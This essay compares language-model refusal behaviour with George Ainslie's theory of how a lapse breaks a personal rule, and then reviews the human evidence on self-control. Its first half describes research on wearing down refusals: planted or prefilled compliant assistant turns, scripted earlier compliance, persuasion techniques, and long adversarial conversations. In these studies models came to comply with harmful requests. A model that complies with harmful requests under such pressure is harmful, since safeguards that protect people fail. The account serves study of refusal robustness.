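# Do a language model's refusals fail the way a broken personal rule does?

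## What a refusal is and how a model reads its own earlier replies

Chat assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or for a stranger's private data, but they don't refuse reliably. A model that has answered one request of a kind it normally refuses will often answer the next one too, and refusals can become rarer over a long conversation. On the surface, this resembles what happens when people break a resolution. Someone who vows not to drink and then has one drink tends to have another. When a model that has complied once complies again, has something like a rule broken, or is the model only continuing the text of the conversation?

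The idea of a broken rule comes from George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies why people act against their own long-term plans. In his theory, people keep a personal rule by treating each choice as a sign of how they will choose in all similar cases. A single lapse would therefore make them less confident that they will keep the rule later, which removes a reason to keep it now.

Whether anything like that could happen in a model depends on what it keeps from one reply to the next, and it keeps very little.

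### How one turn reaches the next

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one.

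A conversation is one long text of this kind, with markers showing where the user's turn stops and the assistant's turn starts. The context is all the text a model reads before writing its next reply, including its own earlier replies. When a user sends a third message, the model works from the first two messages and its two answers as well as the new one. Developers see this directly. As Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for programmers who build on Claude, explains, the interface is stateless by default, so the programmer sends the full conversation history with every request. (An optional mode stores the history on Anthropic's side. That saves the resending, but the next reply still depends on the same history.)

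Only the text in the context passes from one turn to the next. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during a conversation. Some products have a memory feature that saves notes and inserts them into later conversations, but those notes are then part of the context too. Someone who lapses on Monday wakes up on Tuesday with a memory of it, a mood and perhaps a craving, whereas a model has only the transcript. Any influence of an earlier lapse on a later refusal therefore has to come through text. Ainslie's mechanism is still possible, since a model could in principle find its lapse in the transcript and use it to forecast its later behaviour, afresh at each turn.

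Earlier replies influence later ones even where no refusal is at stake. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a Claude model to annotate 150 real conversations and found that in roughly 14% of turns the assistant had leaned too heavily on what it had written before. In one case a user moved a story to a new location and the model confused it with the old one. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the general point as an inequality for tasks that the user explains bit by bit. Write U for the user's messages so far and A for the assistant's own earlier messages. Then, on average,

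p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

The model is less likely to be right when it reads its own earlier replies along with the user's messages than when it reads the user's messages alone, because its replies contain early guesses about the task that later messages have made outdated. Leaving those replies out recovers much of the lost accuracy. A model that sticks to an outdated guess about a maths problem is presumably not weighing its future self-control, so at least some of the influence of earlier replies can be explained without a theory of personal rules.

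### How developers train refusals

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large amount of text, but it doesn't develop a settled habit of refusing. Developers add that habit in post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. Nguyen (2026) points out in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* that standard post-training measures the model's error only on the assistant's tokens and uses the user's words only as context.

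Post-training also affects how a model predicts the user's words, not just its own. Nguyen gave models an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, then measured the probabilities they assigned to heads and tails. Pretrained models treated the coin as close to fair, while most of the post-trained models gave a higher probability to the side that led to the harmless task.

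Refusals usually come from two stages of training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, an existing model receives a request together with the written safety policy and produces reasoning and an answer. A second model judges the answers and discards the unsafe ones. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the requests alone, without seeing the policy.

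The second stage is reinforcement learning: the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. Earlier OpenAI models earned their reward for correctly refusing or complying. For GPT-5 the reward was

r = h × s

where s rates the safety of the answer from 0 to 1 and h rates its helpfulness from 0 to 1. To take invented numbers, a very useful but plainly unsafe answer earns 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a refusal that gives its reason and offers a safe alternative might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

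A refusal from a recent model is often less than a flat no, because training also rewards partial answers that stay general. Anyone counting lapses therefore has to decide where a safe partial answer ends and a lapse begins. The written policy is also no longer supplied when the model answers users. The model may well recall parts of it while reasoning, but training gave it a tendency to reason and answer as the rewarded examples did. It is unclear whether such a tendency should be called a rule.

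Training data can also show a model what to do after a lapse. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, the fine-tuning examples for Beam included conversations whose earlier turns broke the safety policy. Reflection trained the model only on the last turn of each, in which the assistant recovers and refuses. Safety examples of all kinds made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning set. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and types of harm, and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

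### Why a refusal is a matter of probability

The model produces only probabilities, so a refusal is likely but not guaranteed. Some openings lead to a refusal and others to an answer, and the software samples one using those probabilities. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or compliance) on different runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because the judging model was inconsistent.

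Replies to most requests were more consistent than chance, though. When Larsen examined one of the four models more closely, its decisions varied mainly where the harm is debatable, above all on requests for copyrighted text, and hardly varied on self-harm requests. Larger commercial models are also inconsistent. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took requests from public test sets that a model had refused once, left out the clearly harmful ones and asked each again four times in fresh conversations. Between 1.9% and 15.0% of them, depending on the model, drew a mixture of refusals and answers. A looser way of handling replies on which the judges disagreed gave a range of 21.8% to 34.5%, so these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

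This variation can look like a broken rule even when earlier replies have no influence. Suppose that half of a set of requests each have a 2% chance of an answer and the other half a 50% chance, regardless of earlier replies. In the first round, 26% of the requests get an answer. If only those requests are asked again, about 48% get an answer. The rate rises because the first round selected mostly requests that were more likely to be answered. To separate this selection from any effect of earlier replies, we need a cold baseline, which is the rate of compliance when the same request opens a fresh conversation.

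### When something other than the model declines

Many services also run a separate classifier, a program that screens requests or replies and can block them. A block may look like any other refusal to the user, but according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response carries a refusal code, usually with the policy area that triggered it. The block can come before the model has written anything or partway through a reply. Anthropic says that sending the same request to the same model again usually brings another refusal, so classifier blocks are generally more consistent than refusals the model writes itself.

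Classifiers can account for a large share of refusals. Jordan sent 7,664 test requests to Anthropic's Opus 5. The classifier blocked 794, and the model refused 790 in its own words. For Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, the classifier blocked none. Jordan left the blocks out of the analysis, arguing that only the model's written refusals can respond to the conversation. That may be too strong, since a classifier that reads the whole conversation could also give a different result as the conversation grows. But the classifier is a separate program, so a change in its result wouldn't show whether the model treats its own earlier reply as a precedent.

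Someone reading a transcript could mistake a change of model for a refusal that gave way. Developers can have a blocked request passed automatically to a second model, and Anthropic then sends later turns of the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour.

### Whose words stand in the model's turn

The markers in a context show which text belongs to the assistant's turn, but not who wrote it. Anthropic tells programmers that the earlier assistant messages in a request need not come from Claude and that programmers may write them themselves. A planted reply is text that someone else has placed in the model's turn. It is also called a prefill, although Anthropic uses that word only for planted text at the end of the context, which the model continues as part of the same reply. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject a prefill in this narrow sense but still accept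 planted replies in earlier turns. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the entire context.

In a harmless example from *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026), the experimenters showed a model a complete maths problem, inserted an assistant turn that presented the problem as already solved, with a wrong number as the checked result, and then asked for the final answer. A model that repeats the wrong number is relying on a solution it never produced.

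Planted replies let researchers separate having complied from having a compliant reply in the context, which normally occur together. The separation is imperfect because a model may react differently to text it did not write. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely models spread their probabilities over possible next tokens. Post-trained models spread them markedly less when continuing their own replies than when continuing another model's replies to the same questions. Pretrained models and the smallest post-trained ones, at around two billion parameters, showed no such gap. One large model could also report, when asked, that someone had planted the opening of its answer. These tests all used innocuous topics, so they don't show whether the difference extends to refusals.

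### Three patterns that look alike

People who say that a model's refusals "wear down" may mean any of three patterns, and only compliance that follows compliance resembles a lapse in Ainslie's sense. In this pattern, the model gives a reply it would normally withhold, and a comparable request then succeeds more often than it would have without the earlier reply, which is the suspected cause. In *Persuading large language models to comply with objectionable requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which the context already held a scripted reply complying with a smaller request. According to Jordan's summary, this raised the share of requests that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%.

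Not every earlier answer has this effect. Jordan had nine models answer a harmless factual question, then asked them for a damning opinion about a real institution, which they often decline to give. Compliance fell on all nine, by 17.8 percentage points on average, though the drop disappeared on requests from public test sets. An earlier refusal can matter as much as an earlier answer. When the models had first refused a more extreme version of the same question, compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% for Opus 5 but fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results from one family of models therefore don't reliably predict how another will behave.

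Refusal erosion is a fall in how often a model refuses comparable requests as a conversation goes on. It does not require an earlier lapse. If length alone weakened the effect of training, erosion could in principle appear even where the model had refused every earlier request, or where the earlier turns were harmless chat.

Persuasion changes the model's response through the user's words, such as an argument or a claim to authority. It can work in the first message, so it needs neither a long context nor an earlier reply from the model. Meincke and colleagues tested seven techniques from the psychology of influence over 126,000 conversations, and compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% on average. The strongest of the seven was the scripted earlier compliance, so the average combines the effect of persuasion with the effect of the model having already complied.

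In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a simulated user pressure three open models for up to 101 turns. The share of safe replies fell from at least 85% at the start to between 15% and 44% at the end. The user kept pushing, the context kept growing, and the models' own unsafe replies accumulated in it, so any of the three could have contributed to the drop. To show that those replies caused it, an experimenter would have to change them while keeping the pressure and length the same.

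## Ainslie's theory of why one lapse weakens a personal rule

Ainslie's mechanism is at work only when the loss of confidence after a first lapse produces the second. One drink can also lead to another because the first brings on a craving, or because the friends who poured it pour a second. A second lapse is therefore not enough to show the mechanism at work, in a person or in a language model.

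Ainslie states the theory most fully in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), which starts with how people value delayed rewards.

### Why preferences reverse

Economists usually assume that people discount the future exponentially, so that each day of delay takes the same percentage off a reward's remaining value. Ainslie argues that a different curve fits the choices of people and animals better:

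V = A / (1 + kD)

A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. With k = 1 per day, delaying an immediate reward by a day halves its value, but delaying a reward from day ten to day eleven lowers its value by only about 8%. This pattern, in which value falls steeply at first and then very slowly, is called hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gets a chance to drink every five days. Drinking is worth 4 to her immediately. Staying sober is worth 10, but the benefit arrives two days later. When the drink is in front of her, drinking is worth 4.00 and staying sober is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so she drinks. A day earlier, drinking was worth 4/2 = 2.00 and staying sober was worth 10/4 = 2.50, so she would have chosen to stay sober. Her preference switches eight hours before the drink becomes available, although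 she has learned nothing new about either option.

Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal. Moving both rewards a day closer multiplies both values by the same factor, so whichever was ahead stays ahead. *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures's review of Ainslie's 2001 book of the same name, quotes an informal demonstration of the reversal. When Ainslie offers a roomful of people an imaginary $100 now or $200 in three years, more than half usually take the $100. When he offers $100 in six years or $200 in nine, almost everyone prefers the $200.

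### Choosing for a whole series at once

The drinker's trouble comes from deciding one evening at a time. If she bundled several evenings into a single decision, she would compare the total discounted value of all the drinks with that of all the sober evenings. The table shows these totals as they look to her on the first evening. It also shows the totals for an exponential discounter, for whom a reward keeps 57.7% of its value with each day of delay. At that rate, the choice about a single evening looks exactly the same to both of them.

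| Evenings decided together | Hyperbolic, drinking | Hyperbolic, sober | Exponential, drinking | Exponential, sober |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 4.58 | 4.26 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 5.03 | 5.35 | 4.27 | 3.56 |

The hyperbolic discounter switches to preferring sobriety when the choice covers three evenings together. Drinking is worth 0.67 more on the first evening. On the later evenings both rewards are still far off, so staying sober is worth more, by 0.58 on the second and 0.41 on the third. Those two differences add up to 0.99, which outweighs the 0.67 from the first evening.

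An exponential discounter scales down the values of drinking and staying sober by the same factor for each later evening, so drinking leads by the same ratio however many evenings she adds. If her discount rate were low enough for her to prefer staying sober, she would prefer it however far away the evening was, and she would have no temptation to control.

The difference comes from how the two curves discount distant rewards. Ainslie compares an exponential and a hyperbolic discounter who both value a reward of 10 at 1 when it is ten time units away. For ten such rewards spaced ten units apart, the exponential discounter's total is 1.11, and adding more rewards can never raise it to 1.2. The hyperbolic discounter's total is 3.08 and keeps growing as the series gets longer.

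Bundling doesn't depend on the exact hyperbola, though. The economist David Laibson proposed a curve, now standard in behavioural economics, that is exponential except that every delayed reward also loses a fixed share of its value. If that share is 65% and there is no other discounting, drinking wins 4.0 to 3.5 over one evening but loses 5.4 to 7.0 over two. Ainslie accepts that bundling can work on such a curve if the person already discounts slowly over the long run, but he objects that people are born impatient, so their long-run patience itself needs explaining. He may be right about human development, but the mechanism requires only that near and far values conflict and that the far ones add up to enough to change the choice.

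### What tonight's choice is worth as a precedent

Bundling shows that the drinker would choose sobriety if she had to decide for all three evenings at once. But she only has to decide about tonight, and to her the most attractive plan is to drink now and stay sober afterwards. That plan is worth 4.00 + 1.25 + 0.77 = 6.02, more than three sober evenings. Five days later, the same plan will look best again. Any theory of willpower has to explain what stops her from drinking "just this once" every time.

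In Ainslie's theory, a drinker trying to stay sober is playing a game against her later selves. A self here means the person at one moment. The game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if everyone defects. Each self would like to drink on its own evening and have the others stay sober. A later self can't punish an earlier one for drinking, but it sees the lapse and may conclude that there is no sober pattern left to protect.

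Ainslie, in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (2007), illustrates this with a game for a lecture audience. He asks each person in turn to cooperate, which earns everybody in the room a dime, including the player, or to defect, which earns the player alone a dollar. The game stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people have played. If the first twenty all cooperate, each has two dollars, and if they all defect, each has one. But cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if it leads more than nine later players to cooperate who otherwise wouldn't have. If most people before her defected, she can't expect to reverse the trend, so she defects too. If most of them cooperated, she has reason to fear that her defection would end a pattern she profits from. Nobody plays twice, so revenge is pointless, and a defection does harm only by changing what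 later players expect.

The drinker's position can be put the same way. Suppose that she expects to stay sober on the two later evenings with probability p if she resists tonight, and with probability q if she drinks. Resisting costs her 0.67 tonight, and staying sober on both later evenings is worth 0.99 more than drinking on both. She should therefore resist only if

(p − q) × 0.99 > 0.67

Tonight's choice has to change her expected chance of staying sober on later evenings by about 67 percentage points. The required change falls to 43 points with four later evenings and 29 points with nine, so a rule is easier to keep when more evenings depend on it.

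Her reason to resist depends on how much her forecast depends on tonight's choice, not on her confidence alone. Ainslie illustrates this with a thought experiment by his colleague John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Resisting seems pointless. It also seems pointless if the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now, since one cigarette will do no harm. In both cases p equals q, so nothing offsets the 0.67. Abstaining is worth the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt and today's choice bears on it.

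One lapse can lead to another. Suppose the drinker at first expects 90% sobriety if she resists and 15% if she drinks. The 75-point gap is enough to make her resist. One evening she drinks anyway, perhaps because the temptation is unusually strong. Five days later she trusts herself less, and expects 50% sobriety if she resists and 10% if she drinks. The gap is now 40 points, worth about 0.40, but she would still give up 0.67 by resisting. She drinks again, although the drink is no more attractive than before.

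A large enough fall in confidence can do this by itself. Once she expects no more than 60% sobriety even after a successful evening, the gap can't reach 67 points, whatever she expects after a lapse. But a small fall that leaves the gap intact should do no damage, so the theory doesn't imply that every lapse starts a collapse.

The forecast also feeds back on itself, which is why Ainslie calls the process recursive self-prediction. Ainslie's *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (2009) gives the example of a dieter who faces tempting food and guesses that she will resist it. The guess makes the benefits of the diet seem more likely, so she has more to lose by eating and is more likely to resist. Then she thinks of a loophole. She suspects that she may use it and later judge that she cheated, so her confidence drops, and the benefits she expects from the diet weigh less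 against the food. By this point, her estimate of what she will do may matter more than the food or the diet.

This makes the theory hard to test. Two people with identical incentives can make opposite choices because they began with different expectations, and Ainslie accepts that no one could predict a person's choice from her incentives alone. So unless someone also measures what the person expected, the theory is compatible with both a collapse and a recovery after a lapse.

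### Bright lines, excuses and ground given up

The gap between the two forecasts helps to explain why some rules hold up better than others. Take a rule against drinking "too much". It is unclear whether a third glass breaks it, so the drinker can have the glass and still put her chance of moderation next time at, say, 60%. Even if refusing would have raised that to 90%, the gap of 30 points is too small to stop her, and she can reason the same way at the next party.

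"No drinks at all" is a bright line, a rule she can't break without knowing it, so her forecast falls much further after a glass. It also leaves her no similar rule to fall back on, because any small shift in the boundary between some alcohol and none invites further shifts. Ainslie points out that a dieter, by contrast, can always swap one author's diet for another, since no particular limit on food stands out. He cites estimates that about half of alcoholics manage to stop drinking, while only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. These figures fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because drinking and eating differ in many other ways.

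The same clarity makes a breach more damaging. Ainslie compares two vegetarians. One avoids meat to conserve the earth's resources and has no strong reason never to backslide. The other believes that animals are fellow souls and that eating them is murder. A single lapse could make her doubt her basic character, so she has a much stronger motive to avoid one. People who experience a rule as part of who they are ("I'm not the kind of person who gets drunk") have a lot to lose with every choice.

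An excuse can limit the damage by taking a choice out of the series. Someone who drinks at a wedding, and sincerely regards weddings as different, has learned little about what she will do on ordinary evenings, so she has little reason to change her forecast for those. But she is judging her own case while she wants the drink. Ainslie describes an alcoholic who reasons that New Year's Eve doesn't count. The same reasoning could excuse her birthday, a friend's birthday, or Saturdays. An excuse works best when it is rare and she can't produce it at will. If she later decides that it was a pretext, the evening becomes a lapse, so she has a motive not to examine it too closely. In Ainslie's view, this is one source of denial, since someone who never admits that she lapsed can go on expecting to keep the rule.

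After repeated failures in one kind of situation, a person may stop applying the rule there. Ainslie gives the examples of smokers who say they have to smoke after a meal and people who say they can't get themselves to speak in public. Giving up the rule in one situation protects it in others. If after-meal cigarettes no longer count, smoking one isn't evidence that she will smoke in the morning. But where she has given up the rule, she is like the smoker whom the angel has told that she will go on smoking. She expects to fail whatever she does now, so she has no reason to try.

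In the worst case, the loss of confidence spreads until a person can't make herself any new promise that she would believe. *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (Ainslie, 2013) compares the hopeless addict, who has broken every promise she can think of, to a bankrupt. Alcoholics Anonymous and similar groups advise staying sober one day at a time. Ainslie reads this as a way to start again with very little trust, because an addict can still believe a promise for one day when she can't believe one for life.

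### A reputation with oneself

This account has a gap. Suppose the drinker knows there are exactly three evenings and how she will weigh each one. On the last evening she has no later ones to protect, and drinking outweighs staying sober by 4.00 to 3.33, so she drinks. She can foresee this on the second evening, so staying sober then can't protect the third, and she drinks on the second as well. The same reasoning applies to the first. The rule fails on all three evenings because she learns nothing about herself from her choices.

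An endless or unpredictable series avoids the problem of a known last evening, which is presumably why the lecture game stops without warning. But it doesn't explain why one lapse should make another more likely. The economists Bénabou and Tirole call Ainslie "elusive" on this point in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). Their own answer is that people don't know how strong their will is and find out by watching what they do.

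In their model a person faces the same problem on two successive days. Each morning she can give in at once or try to hold out. If she tries, a craving comes later in the day, and she either perseveres or gives up partway. Some invented numbers that meet the model's conditions show how it works:

- Giving in at once is worth a = 3.
- Trying and then giving up is worth b = 4.
- Persevering is worth B = 10 later, but the craving costs c = 2 now.

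A craving makes the cost of persevering feel larger than it is. The felt cost is the actual cost of 2 divided by the person's strength of will, which is 0.5 if her will is strong and 0.31 if it is weak. Persevering therefore feels like a cost of 4 to a strong-willed person and 6.45 to a weak-willed one. The benefit of persevering over giving up is B − b = 6, so if nothing else were at stake, the strong-willed person would persevere and the weak-willed one would give up.

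She doesn't know whether she is strong or weak. She feels the strength of the craving while it lasts, but the next day she remembers only what she did. The next morning, giving in at once is also tempting, because it is worth 3 but feels like 5. Trying is worth 10 − 2 = 8 if she is strong and 4 if she is weak, so she will try only if she thinks there is at least a 25% chance that she is strong.

This gives even a weak-willed person a reason to persevere on the first day. Strong people never give up, so remembering that she gave up would prove to her that she is weak. She wouldn't try on the second day, and would get 3 instead of 4. If λ is the probability that she will remember a lapse, and β is her strength of will, then, leaving out ordinary discounting between the days, she has reason to persevere when

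c/β − (B − b) < λ(b − a)

With these numbers, the left side is 6.45 − 6 = 0.45 and the right side is λ × 1. If she is sure to remember a lapse, the stake of 1 keeps her going. If she would remember it only 40% of the time, the stake is worth 0.40 and she gives up. This is one reason why keeping a diary of lapses could help, even though it doesn't restrict her choices.

The stake can make her persevere every time only if she begins with at least a 25% belief that she is strong. Suppose she begins at 20%. If weak people always persevered, she would learn nothing from a clean first day, so she would still be at 20% and wouldn't try on the second. In the model's equilibrium, weak people persevere three times out of four, so a clean day raises her belief to exactly 25%. Below a certain level of confidence, a person never tests her will. Outside control can keep her there, because if someone else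 locks the drinks away on the first day, she stays sober but learns nothing about herself.

Bénabou and Tirole also model excuses. In a second version of their model, the craving is worse on some days than on others, and giving up on a very bad day may be sensible. A rule that allows for bad days can survive if she can tell afterwards whether the day really was bad. If she can always claim that it was, the rule breaks down. She then gives up on some easy days too, or becomes too strict and holds out on days when she would do better to give in, or does both.

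In both theories, a lapse does harm by lowering the person's confidence in her later choices. For Bénabou and Tirole, she is uncertain about her strength of will, a fixed trait that the lapse reveals. Someone who already knew it exactly would learn nothing from a lapse. They also use a version of Laibson's curve instead of the hyperbola. Ainslie needs no hidden trait or forgetting, and calls their argument a "roundabout route" to the same place. In his account, she is uncertain because her choice and her forecast depend on each other.

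Bénabou and Tirole seem to explain better why a person learns something about herself from a lapse. They considered a version in which she knows her own will and plays an endless game with her later selves, but rejected it partly because it allows infinitely many outcomes. Their own model gives a definite answer, but it requires the strong assumption that she forgets how the temptation felt while remembering how she responded to it. Her belief about her own character affects her only through what she will do on the second day. If she came to think worse of herself but had no later choice in view, she would have no reason in this model to behave differently.

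### Is today's choice evidence or a cause?

Philosophers have raised a more basic objection. Staying sober today may be good evidence that I will be sober tomorrow, but it is unclear why that should give me a reason to do anything. Scott-Kakures takes this objection from the philosopher Michael Bratman. If I reason that I abstained yesterday in the same situation and so will abstain today, I seem to be predicting my behaviour rather than deciding what to do.

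The philosopher Richard Holton, in *Strength of Will* (2009), a set of lecture notes, connects this with Newcomb's problem. A billionaire has put $1,000 in box B and either $1 million or nothing in box A. You may take box A alone or both boxes. In the usual telling, the billionaire is very good at predicting people, and last night he put the million in box A only if he expected you to take that box alone. Taking box A alone is therefore excellent evidence that it contains the million. But the money is already in place, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever is in box A. If staying sober tonight is only a sign of a steady character that you either have or lack, then staying sober in order to see the sign looks like the same mistake as taking box A alone.

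Ainslie's reply, in effect, is that the later selves haven't decided yet. Scott-Kakures suggests that the answer may lie in the *Breakdown of Will* pages containing the lecture game. A player who gives up the dollar learns something about what kind of audience she is in, but she also influences the next players, who see her choice, revise their estimates and act on them. Because they use her choice as evidence, it is also a cause of what they do, whereas in Newcomb's problem nobody is left to use the evidence.

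That answers the charge that today's choice changes nothing, and it partly answers Bratman. Yesterday's sobriety affects whether today's effort is likely to be wasted, even though it isn't in itself a reason to stay sober today. If the drinker's record is good, resisting protects a pattern that will probably continue, but if it is bad, she gives up 0.67 and probably gains nothing. She can therefore take a prediction about herself into account when deciding, just as she would a prediction about the weather.

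Holton also asks whether the beliefs involved ("if I hold out now, I will hold out in the future") are accurate, which is harder to answer. If I stay sober tonight only to improve my record, the record becomes a worse guide to how I will behave under greater pressure. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the person knows that weak-willed people sometimes persevere for the sake of appearances, so she trusts a clean day less. A precedent can still influence her, but only to the extent that she believes it predicts her later behavior.

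*Models of preference reversals and personal rules* (Arló-Costa, 2005) examines whether Ainslie's theory can solve Newcomb's problem, which is still unresolved. Ainslie counts the problem among the thought experiments that support his theory. But the theory of personal rules doesn't depend on the answer, as long as later choices do respond to earlier ones.

### What the mechanism requires

For a lapse to weaken a rule in Ainslie's way, four things have to be true:

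1. The person expects to face similar choices again. With only one evening, resisting costs the drinker 0.67 and protects nothing.
2. Near and far value conflict. She must prefer the larger reward from a distance and the smaller one up close, or there is nothing for a rule to control.
3. She forecasts her own later choices, and the forecast depends on what she does now. She needn't put it into words, and it may feel to her like self-respect or a worry about slipping.
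4. Her present choice responds to that forecast. Someone who predicts her next lapse perfectly, but would have acted the same way without the prediction, is only a good observer of herself.

Someone who lapses again out of habit or craving may also face repeated choices and a conflict between near and far value. Ainslie's explanation differs because it depends on her forecast of her own later choices. If that forecast were fixed, as the angel fixes the smoker's, then on his account an earlier lapse should make no further difference to what she does next.

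## How far evidence from people supports the theory

Experimenters can test bundling fairly directly, because they can make one choice settle a whole series of outcomes. It is much harder to test whether a lapse weakens a rule by making the person less confident that she will keep it. Most of the evidence on this comes from situations that only resemble this one.

### Bundling works when someone else does the bundling

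Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One immediately delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar water, depending on the session. The other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In the bundled sessions, a rat received whatever it had chosen three times in a row before it could choose again. When the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres, so that neither lever was overwhelmingly attractive, the rats chose the delayed reward more often in the bundled sessions. The effect appeared in both halves of the experiment, but the evidence was weaker in the second (p = 0.03) than in the first (p < 0.001).

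The experimenters had fixed the later rewards, so the rats had nothing to predict about their own behavior, and presumably they had made no resolutions. The result supports the arithmetic of bundling but leaves open whether people bundle choices when nothing forces them to.

The arithmetic also fits people's choices. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, asked 252 adults to choose between an imaginary $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until the two seemed equally good. With single payments, people would wait about 266 days for the larger sum. When the same totals were split into instalments, they would wait 443 days for the first of three instalments of the larger sum, and 715 days for the first of nine. The average increases were close to what adding up hyperbolic curves predicts, though people varied a lot. Earlier experiments had increased the total as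 well as the number of payments, which could itself have made people more patient, because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* also found the effect in 302 cigarette smokers. The effect was stronger for losses, which is encouraging for the theory because the future benefits of not smoking are mostly illnesses avoided.

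A personal rule differs from all of these set-ups because the person remains free to choose differently next time. Kirby and Guastello tested something closer to a personal rule in 2001, and Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues repeated the design with smokers in 2010. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* describes the three conditions. One group made a new choice each time. A second group did too, but the experimenters suggested that their first choice would probably predict the later ones. A third group made one binding choice for the whole series. In both studies the suggestion made people more patient, and the binding choice made them more patient still.

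The suggestion is the most interesting condition because it changes only what people expect of themselves, but its effect is modest. In Kirby and Guastello's study, it was significant for food but, as Stein and Madden note, not for money. Ainslie himself acknowledges that the results have not been dramatic with short series and small rewards.

### Thinking about later choices can make people give in

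If nobody points out the link between choices, people may not see it. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will*, offered 80 students a free film rental. Of those who knew of only one choice, 57.5% took a lowbrow film over a more demanding one, compared with 80% of those who knew they would choose again the next week. Khan and Dhar argue that people excuse themselves now because they expect to be good later. In a similar test with magazines, 67% of one group predicted they would pick a serious magazine the following week, but only 36% of a comparable group did.

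Khan and Dhar found the same effect with money. They offered 132 business students 100 rupees immediately or 175 rupees two weeks later. The share who took the smaller sum rose from 37.1% to 64.5% when students knew the offer would be repeated in a month. The rise came from students who scored high on a self-control questionnaire. Among them, the share rose from 21.3% to 64.4%. These are the students one might have expected to use personal rules.

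Another of Khan and Dhar's experiments closely resembles the thought experiment about the smoker and the angel. They offered 160 women a large cookie or a plain fat-free yogurt, and varied what they told the women about the following week.

| What she expected next week | Share choosing the cookie today |
|---|---|
| Nothing (she knew only of today's choice) | 47.5% |
| The same choice again | 70% |
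| A yogurt, whatever she chose today | 90% |
| A cookie, whatever she chose today | 42.5% |

On Ainslie's account, people should give in more often when their future choice is fixed, whether it is virtuous or indulgent, than when it is open. In this experiment, 70% of the women gave in when next week's snack was open, 90% when it was fixed as the virtuous one, and 42.5% when it was fixed as the indulgent one, so the prediction held only in the virtuous case. Ainslie could fairly reply that none of the women had resolved to give up cookies, and that the experimenters fixed next week's snack rather than the woman's next decision. Still, most of these women treated the open future as an excuse to give in rather than a reason to hold back.

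In a further experiment, telling people that today's choice was the best guide to next week's cut the share choosing the cookie from 90% to 53%. But 46.6% of those who knew of only one choice took the cookie, so telling people this seems to have removed the excuse without adding any restraint. A series of two snacks may be too short to show a further effect. In the earlier example of the drinker, bundling two evenings wasn't enough to change her choice either.

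### Why nobody has isolated the effect of a lapse

An experimenter who wanted to test Ainslie's mechanism properly would have to observe a forecast and a choice influencing each other within one person. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, say this internal feedback makes the process hard to study, and Ainslie agrees that it will always be a challenge for the laboratory. Asking people for a forecast can also change their behaviour. Khan and Dhar avoided asking the same people to predict and then choose, because someone who has made a prediction may want to live up to it.

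One experiment that tried to measure self-prediction gave the theory little support. The economists Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann had 200 adults do a long, boring task in two sessions a week apart. Before the first session, participants said how much they meant to do, how much they expected to do and how far they expected to revise these figures before the second. They showed little awareness that their behaviour in the first session would be any guide to their behaviour in the second. Ainslie objects that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated intentions as resolutions. That seems right, but it also means the experiment can't count in favour of the theory.

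Ainslie relies partly on thought experiments, such as the smoker's angel, instead of a direct test. Wang and Monterosso add that both too little and too much confidence are associated with later failures of self-control in addiction and gambling, as one would expect if people try hardest when the outcome is in doubt. These are correlations, though. A heavily dependent smoker may have little confidence because she knows how dependent she is, and may fail because of that dependence.

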